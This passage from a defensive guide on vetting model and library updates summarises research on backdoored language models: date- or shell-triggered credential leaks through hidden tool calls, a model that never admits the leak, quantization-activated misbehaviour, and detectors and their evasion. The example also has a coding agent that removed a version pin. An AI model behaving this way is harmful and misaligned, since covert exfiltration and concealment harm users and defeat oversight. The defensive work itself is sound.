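3. Run the old version twice, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an answer. This shows how much variation to expect without an update.
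4. Compare tool calls, web addresses, code and refusals first, and ordinary wording last.
5. Read the answers that differ most, and ask whether the publisher's reason explains them.
6. Repeat some of the tests with a different date, a different set of tools and different system instructions, both at the start of a conversation and later on.

The reviewer should also compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. An update can make a harmful answer more likely without changing the answers the model gives, and comparing the probabilities can reveal a backdoor even when no test contains its trigger.

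Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that writes code. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, such as an invented project name, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent its web requests to a different address. Bulut gave the original model and each update six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers, none containing the secret phrase, and recorded the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. A language model then read a one-page list of these tokens and a short description of what the update was supposed to change.

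The method Bulut tested flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models and one of 160 clean ones. For LoRA adapters, it flagged 41 of 48 backdoored and one of 48 clean. A simple script that read the same data caught 39 of the 47 backdoored models and 25 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The comparison needs only twelve passes through a model, so any team that can run its model can also run the comparison. But the example tasks were the same kind of work the backdoor affected, and Bulut did not test an attacker trying to avoid detection.

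The brief is also worth copying. If a team asks the publisher what an update should change before the team tests it, the reviewer can compare the results with that answer. When Bulut's brief allowed the web address to change, a reviewer working from the weights flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the new version passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same answer.

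Within that limit, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month could still fail 30 times a month. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need 3 million tests. The tests also have to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of one question don't count as a hundred tests.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. An attacker chooses a trigger that the team's tests are unlikely to contain. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so it allows 262,144⁵, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷, five-token sequences. The chance that 10,000 random sequences include a particular one is about 1 in 10²³. At a million tests per second, testing every possible sequence would take about 39 trillion years.

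Real triggers can be easier to hit than that, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a five-token trigger and tested parts of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. At ten tests per second, trying each token in Gemma's vocabulary by itself would take about seven hours. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, but Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to a partial trigger. The researchers warn that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

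An attacker might instead choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger, as in the chat-template backdoors described earlier. If one customer message in a million contains the phrase, a sample of 10,000 real messages has about a 1% chance of including it.

### Harm that ordinary tests miss

Pallakonda and colleagues used the date as a trigger. Their models handled software tasks normally until the date in the system instructions reached 2026. After that, the models made a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, usually alongside the call the user wanted. The malicious call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests no reply mentioned it.

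The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 standard benchmarks. Four tests of safety and factual accuracy also did not reliably distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because they measure average behaviour and the backdoor activates only when triggered. The trigger in these models was a date, so setting the date forward would have exposed them immediately, but the researchers note that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as a trigger.

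In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an adapter that made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model leak a secret from its machine as soon as the model had access to a shell, a tool for running commands. The attack needed no trigger phrase or date. The model leaked the secret once, at the start of a conversation, and then answered the user's question. Without a shell, it behaved like an ordinary chatbot, so a team that tested it only by chatting would have found nothing wrong.

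The researchers ran the modified model in 45 combinations of tool format and machine setup, and it acted as they had intended in all of them, including staying silent when it had no tools. Instructions not to run commands did not stop it in any of the 20 trials, and it never disclosed the leak when asked what it had done. It also passed all 12 tasks in a small test of general ability, one more than the original model.

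A realistic test would have caught this adapter easily, because it tried to leak the secret in the first conversation where it had access to a shell. The test has to give the model the same tools as the live system and record how it uses them. It also needs more than one kind of prompt. Haryati and Zychlinski's check at first passed a model that worked only with certain prompts, because all the test prompts were of one kind.

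Merging can hide where a backdoor came from. To merge an adapter, someone adds (*α*/*r*)*BA* to *W* and publishes the result as a complete model. Haryati and Zychlinski cite earlier research that found backdoored adapters spreading as people merged and re-uploaded them. This is plausible because adding a second adapter to *W* doesn't remove the first. A team that uses a merged model should ask which adapters went into it. If the publisher names only one, each changed matrix should differ from the original by a matrix of that adapter's rank, apart from rounding error.

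Quantization can also turn a model harmful without any change to the conversion program. Because quantization rounds numbers, many different sets of weights produce the same quantized model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used this to build models that appeared harmless at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF. They tested three models and nine GGUF formats. The quantized models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions, inserted the attacker's content 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

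Converting a model from a signed original, as recommended earlier, protects against a dishonest converter but not against this attack, in which the original publisher causes the harm. A team that runs a GGUF file should therefore test the behaviour of that exact file, with separate tests for each level of compression.

### Detectors and their error rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without requiring prior knowledge of its trigger or effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

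1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It searches the results for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change its answer.
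4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them causes a large change in behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

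Memorisation may help less when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, but succeeded only with simple examples and not in more realistic settings.

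Other detectors examine the weights without running the model on any text. Bulut also wrote a script that lists the tokens most affected by a change in the weights. A language model that read this list flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, correctly describing what all 40 did, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the web address, and none of the 48 backdoored adapters. The adapters changed only the model's attention layers, so half of the list was empty.

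Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their detector for adapters. It calculates 20 statistics from the products *BA* in one layer, such as how much of the change lies in a single direction. For each of three model families, they trained it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each, and it classified them all correctly. But a team would need a similar collection of labelled adapters for its own base model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

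Results from one collection of adapters may not carry over to another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of *BA* perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in its tests, but size was among the weakest signs of a backdoor in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. There, the Frobenius norm alone scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for adapters to image models, had no false alarms on clean adapters trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. However, its unadjusted scores also rose with the amount of training data.

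Few of these studies tested attackers who try to avoid detection. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used only the weights to find part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar also tested eight models trained to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of their weights, but no longer in the combined ranking that the detector uses.

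| Detector | Backdoored models or adapters found | Clean ones flagged | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 36 of 41 with a fixed response, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 | Mainly finds fixed trigger phrases |
| Bulut's comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 models, 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160 models, 1 of 48 adapters | Needs example tasks of the right kind |
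| Bulut's summary of weights | 40 of 47 models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 models, 0 of 48 adapters | Misses adapters and small changes |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector | 50 of 50 adapters in each of three families | 0 of 50 in each | Needs hundreds of labelled adapters |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 models | None as backdoored, but all 17 as "suspicious" | Does not clear clean models |

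The rows come from different models and attacks, so they don't give a ranking of the detectors. They show that a detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub uses Bulut's summary of weights to check 1,000 updates, one of which contains a backdoor. The hub would have an 85% chance of catching the bad update, but would also flag about 22 good ones. A team that reviews 50 updates a year would get about one false alarm, which it could easily investigate.

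Teams that can run the model can also sample from it at high temperature. Pallakonda and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 2.0, their backdoored models made the malicious tool call in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests without the trigger, while the clean model never did. However, the researchers knew which call to look for, and a team would have to recognise an unfamiliar one.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

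Better testing is unlikely to produce a detector that finds every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

The first covers a defender who can run both the original and backdoored models but can't look inside them. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly make a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the two models differ. Any classifier can be backdoored this way, so a side-by-side comparison like the one above can't guarantee that an update is clean.

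Someone who can look inside the model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result therefore covers a defender who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which some of the weights are random numbers that training does not change. An attacker can choose these numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look random. To tell them apart from truly random numbers, the defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

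Under standard assumptions in cryptography, the theorem rules out a general method that certifies any model as clean just by running it. It doesn't show that anyone has published an undetectable backdoor. Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and the detectors above find many of them. The second proof doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

### Deciding on the support adapter

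Suppose the stranger's update in the invented example has no harmful lines in its chat template, so the colleague has to judge it by its weights. The script finds that all 128 pairs of matrices have changed, which is consistent with retraining. On 1,000 past customer questions, the old and new versions give different refund advice in 60 cases, and most of the new answers are better. The new version produces no unexpected web addresses or tool calls, and a scanner finds nothing suspicious.

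The team can now say that the update does roughly what its publisher claims and, with 95% confidence, that the new version would produce unexpected web addresses or tool calls for fewer than about 0.3% of questions like the ones tested. It can't say that the adapter has no backdoor, so it also has to consider who made the adapter and what the company would gain from the update. If the volunteer had made the update and confirmed it through the saved contact details, the same results might be enough to accept it. Here, a stranger took over the repository and nobody can confirm why, so the company decides that slightly better refund answers aren't worth the risk and keeps the March version.

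In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. This is another reason not to rely on a publisher's assurance that nearly all the data was clean.

Since a review can miss a backdoor in any update, the company also has to limit what the assistant can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in a system that can write to a database. The assistant's server currently holds a password for the whole order database. If the assistant could look up only the order of the customer it was talking to, and a person approved each refund, a backdoored adapter could still give bad advice but couldn't copy every customer's details or issue refunds on its own.

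The experiments support this approach. Haryati and Zychlinski's model never leaked anything when it had no shell, and a restricted network stopped the leak even when the model attempted it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. In their tests, it caught every malicious call, though all of them used the same command, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. These controls work even if no one knows the trigger, because they check or restrict the model's actions.

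## When to take an update, and how to undo a bad one

A team that never updates anything is safe from malicious updates but keeps every flaw in the versions it has. How much that matters depends on what the team would be updating.

Model files seldom need an urgent fix. The weights the appliance company approved in March will work just as well in December, and a new version is usually meant to improve the model's answers, which can wait. The main exceptions are a security flaw in the model's remote code and the discovery that the approved files are malicious.

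Libraries that load models need urgent fixes more often than the models do. Some of the flaws in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM described earlier left even teams with pinned models at risk until they updated the library.

### The cost of old versions

The credit agency Equifax took more than two months to install an available fix for its web software, and its 2017 breach exposed data on over 140 million people (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025, *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*). The same paper found that over 60% of projects using popular libraries from Maven, a public collection of Java libraries, relied on an outdated version when a newer compatible one was available. Updating would have fixed known flaws in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%. The study did not measure the risk of a deliberate attack.

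Updating routinely brings fixes sooner than waiting for security warnings. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Maven projects took to adopt a new release. The median was 110.6 days for projects that showed no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. It was 73.2 days where Dependabot proposed updates after a security warning, and 10.4 days where it proposed every new version. Projects that set up routine updates may also be better run in other ways, so Dependabot may not explain the whole difference.

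The kernel flaw in Transformers shows how routine updates can help. A team that installed every release seven days after it came out would have had the fix 74 days before NVD published its warning.

### "Pinning Is Futile"

Some researchers conclude that software developers should pin versions less often. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 232,836 of about 1.08 million packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript software, depended on at least one package with a known flaw. It recommends letting the installer apply small updates automatically.

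*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested whether pinning protects npm users from malicious updates. For 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects, it worked out what npm would have installed at five points over a year, once with the project's own settings and once with every direct dependency pinned. For each result, it counted the dependency links through which npm would accept a new version automatically.

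Pinning barely reduced the average number of links, from 432 to 428, while the average number of dependencies with known flaws rose from 2.1 to 2.7. The drop in links was small mainly because most dependencies are indirect. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies, which its developers could pin, and 150 indirect ones, which they couldn't pin in the same way.

In large projects, pinning made matters worse. npm tries to find one version of each package that suits every part of a project. A pin makes that harder, so npm installs extra copies, which can bring in further dependencies. In He and colleagues' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of open links by

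−0.519 + 0.084 ln(*N*)

where *N* is the total number of dependencies. This is zero when ln(*N*) is about 6.2, or *N* is about 480. The researchers put the crossover at 498, presumably from unrounded figures, and 26% of the GitHub projects were above it.

The title overstates the result. He and colleagues advise application developers to use a lock file, which pins more completely because it records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Their simulation also assumed that nobody updated a pin all year. They note that the increase they found in large projects occurs because npm installs several versions of one package, which most other installers don't do.

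The support assistant depends on only four repositories on the model hub, and the company has pinned them all, so the npm result doesn't apply to them. The result is more relevant to the Python packages on the same server. If the company pinned Transformers but not the packages that Transformers installs, an attacker could still reach the server through one of those packages, so the company also needs a lock file.

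### Flagged models that stay in use

A pinned model can stay in use long after someone has found a problem with it. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models at 21,313 places in 5,040 GitHub projects and in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces. Developers had also built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and only 43 of the new models were themselves flagged. Of the 24 models descended from the widely used text classifier with the unsafe pickle file, four had switched to safetensors.

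These figures probably overstate the danger. The most referenced model is a Hugging Face test file, and a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs it. But a warning on one model's page doesn't reach people who use models built from it, so a team has to record which models its own were built from.

### Waiting before an update

A waiting period is a fixed delay between an update's publication and its adoption, in the hope that someone else will discover an attack in the meantime. William Woodruff argued for waiting periods for software packages in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

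Software tools adopted the idea quickly. Dependabot added an optional delay in July 2025, and the JavaScript installers pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm followed between September 2025 and February 2026. The Python installers uv and pip now have one too, which matters for the libraries that load models. Dependabot made a three-day wait its default in July 2026, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains, though Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately.

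Few projects turned on the delay while it was optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 adopted the delay in its first ten months. Seven days was the most common choice. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool.

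These settings cover software packages, so a team has to time its own wait for a model. It should count from the day its monitoring first detected the new commit, because a commit's date can be earlier than the day it was published. Dependabot mistakenly used the commit's date for GitHub Actions, so a version with an old commit could pass a seven-day wait one day after its release. If the owner uploads another commit during the wait, that commit needs its own wait.

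### How long attacks stayed hidden

The table shows how long it took to discover or remove the malicious version in cases with known dates. The times for Nx, a set of tools for JavaScript developers, and durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python, come from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026). The time for chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages, comes from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The fake Qwen2 model contained no real weights, only a pickle file that gave an attacker control of the machine, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

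| Case | Time to discovery or removal | Would a 14-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| durabletask, May 2026 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | About 4 hours | Yes |
| Cyberhaven's extension, December 2024 | About 1 day | Yes |
| Mir2k's models, November 2026 | 1 day after the template change, 5 days after the first upload | Yes |
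| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 3 days | Yes |
| The Great Suspender, October 2020 | About 4 months to removal, though some users noticed sooner | Unclear |
| ShadyPanda's long-clean extensions, mid-2024 | More than a year | No |

Much shorter waits would have stopped several of these attacks. Datadog Security Labs says that waiting even one day would have kept out the malicious versions of axios, another JavaScript package. But the table includes only attacks that someone discovered, and most of them involved popular software. He and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to report and remove.

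Waiting also does nothing if the attacker doesn't publish a new version. In June 2026, an attacker moved 23 version tags of a popular GitHub Action to a malicious commit. Projects that used those tags ran the attacker's code at their next build. Pinning to the earlier commit would have protected them. GitHub warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, a maintainer who turns hostile, or a compromised build system.

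### Who looks during the wait

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to update use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that waiting can't work if everyone does it. It proposes that package sites hold each new release in a queue for a few days, where scanners and volunteers can examine it. The site would also notify maintainers of each queued release, so they could stop one that an attacker had uploaded. Debian already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" version.

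In carlana's forum thread on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff replied that people who wait to update rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Such companies found the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM, two widely used developer tools, without needing reports from victims. If that is typical, waiting would still work even with every user doing it.

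The reply is persuasive for code and chat templates, because Malspark found Mir2k's altered templates by scanning the whole hub rather than waiting for victims. It is less persuasive for backdoored weights, because the available detectors miss many of them and no public service appears to check every new adapter.

An adapter with few users is also less likely to get a careful look. Suppose each early user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a problem. With 2,000 early users, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. With 20, it is about 2%. Waiting would therefore do little to protect the appliance company from a bad update to the volunteer's adapter.

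The following waits are reasonable starting points:

| What the team is updating | Usual wait | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Model, adapter or dataset | 14 days | A security fix to remote code, once someone has read it |
| Loading library and the packages it installs | 7 days | A security fix named in a public advisory, once it passes the team's tests |

The team should find the exact version number in the advisory itself, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. It should review the update while it waits and report anything it finds, which also makes it less of a free rider. Before adopting the update, the team should search for reports from other users, because the hub may not have acted on them yet.

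### A safe rollout

1. Load the new version on an isolated machine with no network connection and no real credentials. Record which files it opens and what it tries to connect to.
2. Run the side-by-side tests from the previous section with fake tools.
3. Send a small share of customers to the new version, and keep each customer on one version for the whole conversation.
4. Compare tool calls, web addresses, refunds and complaints between the two versions over the same hours.
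5. If nothing unexplained appears, widen the share in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and then everyone.
6. Keep the old version loaded for another two weeks, so that going back only means redirecting customers.

The right starting share depends on how many conversations the service handles. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 100, a team needs about 300 conversations. If the support assistant handles 2,000 a day, collecting 300 would take 15 days with a 1% share and a day and a half with a 10% share. With the larger share, the team gets an answer sooner but puts ten times as many customers at risk each day.

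A small share of customers doesn't limit harmful code that runs on loading. One server is enough to leak a password, even if it never answers a customer. The team should therefore withhold these permissions from the first test onwards, and keep withholding them after the rollout:

- connections to any outside address that the assistant doesn't need, including uploads to the hub
- write access to the private copy and the manifests
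- access tokens for the hub, since the servers load from the private copy
- passwords that open a whole database
- a shell or any other tool for running commands
- refunds or other payments without a person's approval

### After a bad update

The team should first stop new servers from loading the bad version and send customers back to the old one. The order of the remaining steps can vary, but the team should copy the evidence before it wipes any machine.

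**The team should find every deployment that loaded the commit.** Start-up records and manifests cover the official servers, but the team should also search caches, container images, laptops and any models made by merging or converting the bad one. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated an experimental project and pulled in the malicious version of LiteLLM. The project was outside the company's monitored systems, and staff found the infection only because the machine was unusually busy.

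**To undo a bad update, the team should return to the last approved manifest.** It should restore the old files from the private copy and check their hashes before loading them. If the bad version ran code, the team has to rebuild the whole machine, because the code may have installed something else.

**The team should replace every credential the process could reach**, including those that show no sign of misuse. Schneider describes an attack on the software company Grafana Labs in May 2026. The company detected the attack on the day it began and replaced many access tokens, but missed one. The attackers used that token to stay in the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom five days later. The team should list the credentials before it starts, make the changes from a clean machine and check that each old credential has stopped working. If only the weights or template were bad,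 the list should cover everything the model's tools could use.

The team should preserve the bad artifact, its hashes, the server's disk and memory, and the records of what the model did. It should store the artifact where no program can load it by accident.

**The user should report the repository to the hub** and include the commit and file hashes, so that the hub and other users can search for copies. The people who found the fake Qwen2 model also told Amazon, whose cloud hosted the attacker's server.

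### The support assistant, hour by hour

In the invented example, a thief steals ExampleLab's upload token in November and publishes an update to the base model. One changed Python file looks like a speed improvement but collects passwords when the model loads. The appliance company's reviewer misses this. The code checks for a network connection first, so it does nothing on the isolated machine, and nobody reports a problem during the 14-day wait.

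The company then moves two of its 20 servers to the new version. Two days later, at 9:00, ExampleLab announces the theft and gives the commit's hash.

| Time | What the team does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Compares the hash with its manifests | Two servers are running the bad version |
| 9:10 | Sends all customers to the other 18 servers and freezes updates | The assistant keeps working |
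| 9:20 | Cuts the two servers off from the network, leaves them switched on and copies their memory and disks | The firewall blocked their attempts to reach an unknown address |
| 10:00 | Searches the whole company's records for the commit, the file hashes and that address | An analyst's test machine downloaded the bad version ten days ago, after a coding agent removed the pin |
| 10:15 | Isolates and copies the test machine, and cancels the order-database password stored on it | The machine sent data to the unknown address |
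| 11:00 | Replaces every other credential the three machines could reach, and tests the old ones | One old key still works, so the team cancels it |
| 13:00 | Reads the database's access records | Someone used the stolen password to copy 1,900 orders |
| 14:00 | Sends the hashes and the address to Hugging Face and ExampleLab, and asks its lawyers whom it must notify | The company has to tell the affected customers |
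| 16:00 | Wipes and rebuilds the three machines, and loads the previous version on the two servers | Every file matches the manifest |

The two live servers leaked nothing, because they could connect only to the services they needed. The test machine had an open connection and a password that someone had forgotten to remove.

ExampleLab publishes a clean version that evening. The company starts a new 14-day wait. It uses the saved contact details to ask ExampleLab to confirm the new commit and explain how the thief got the token.
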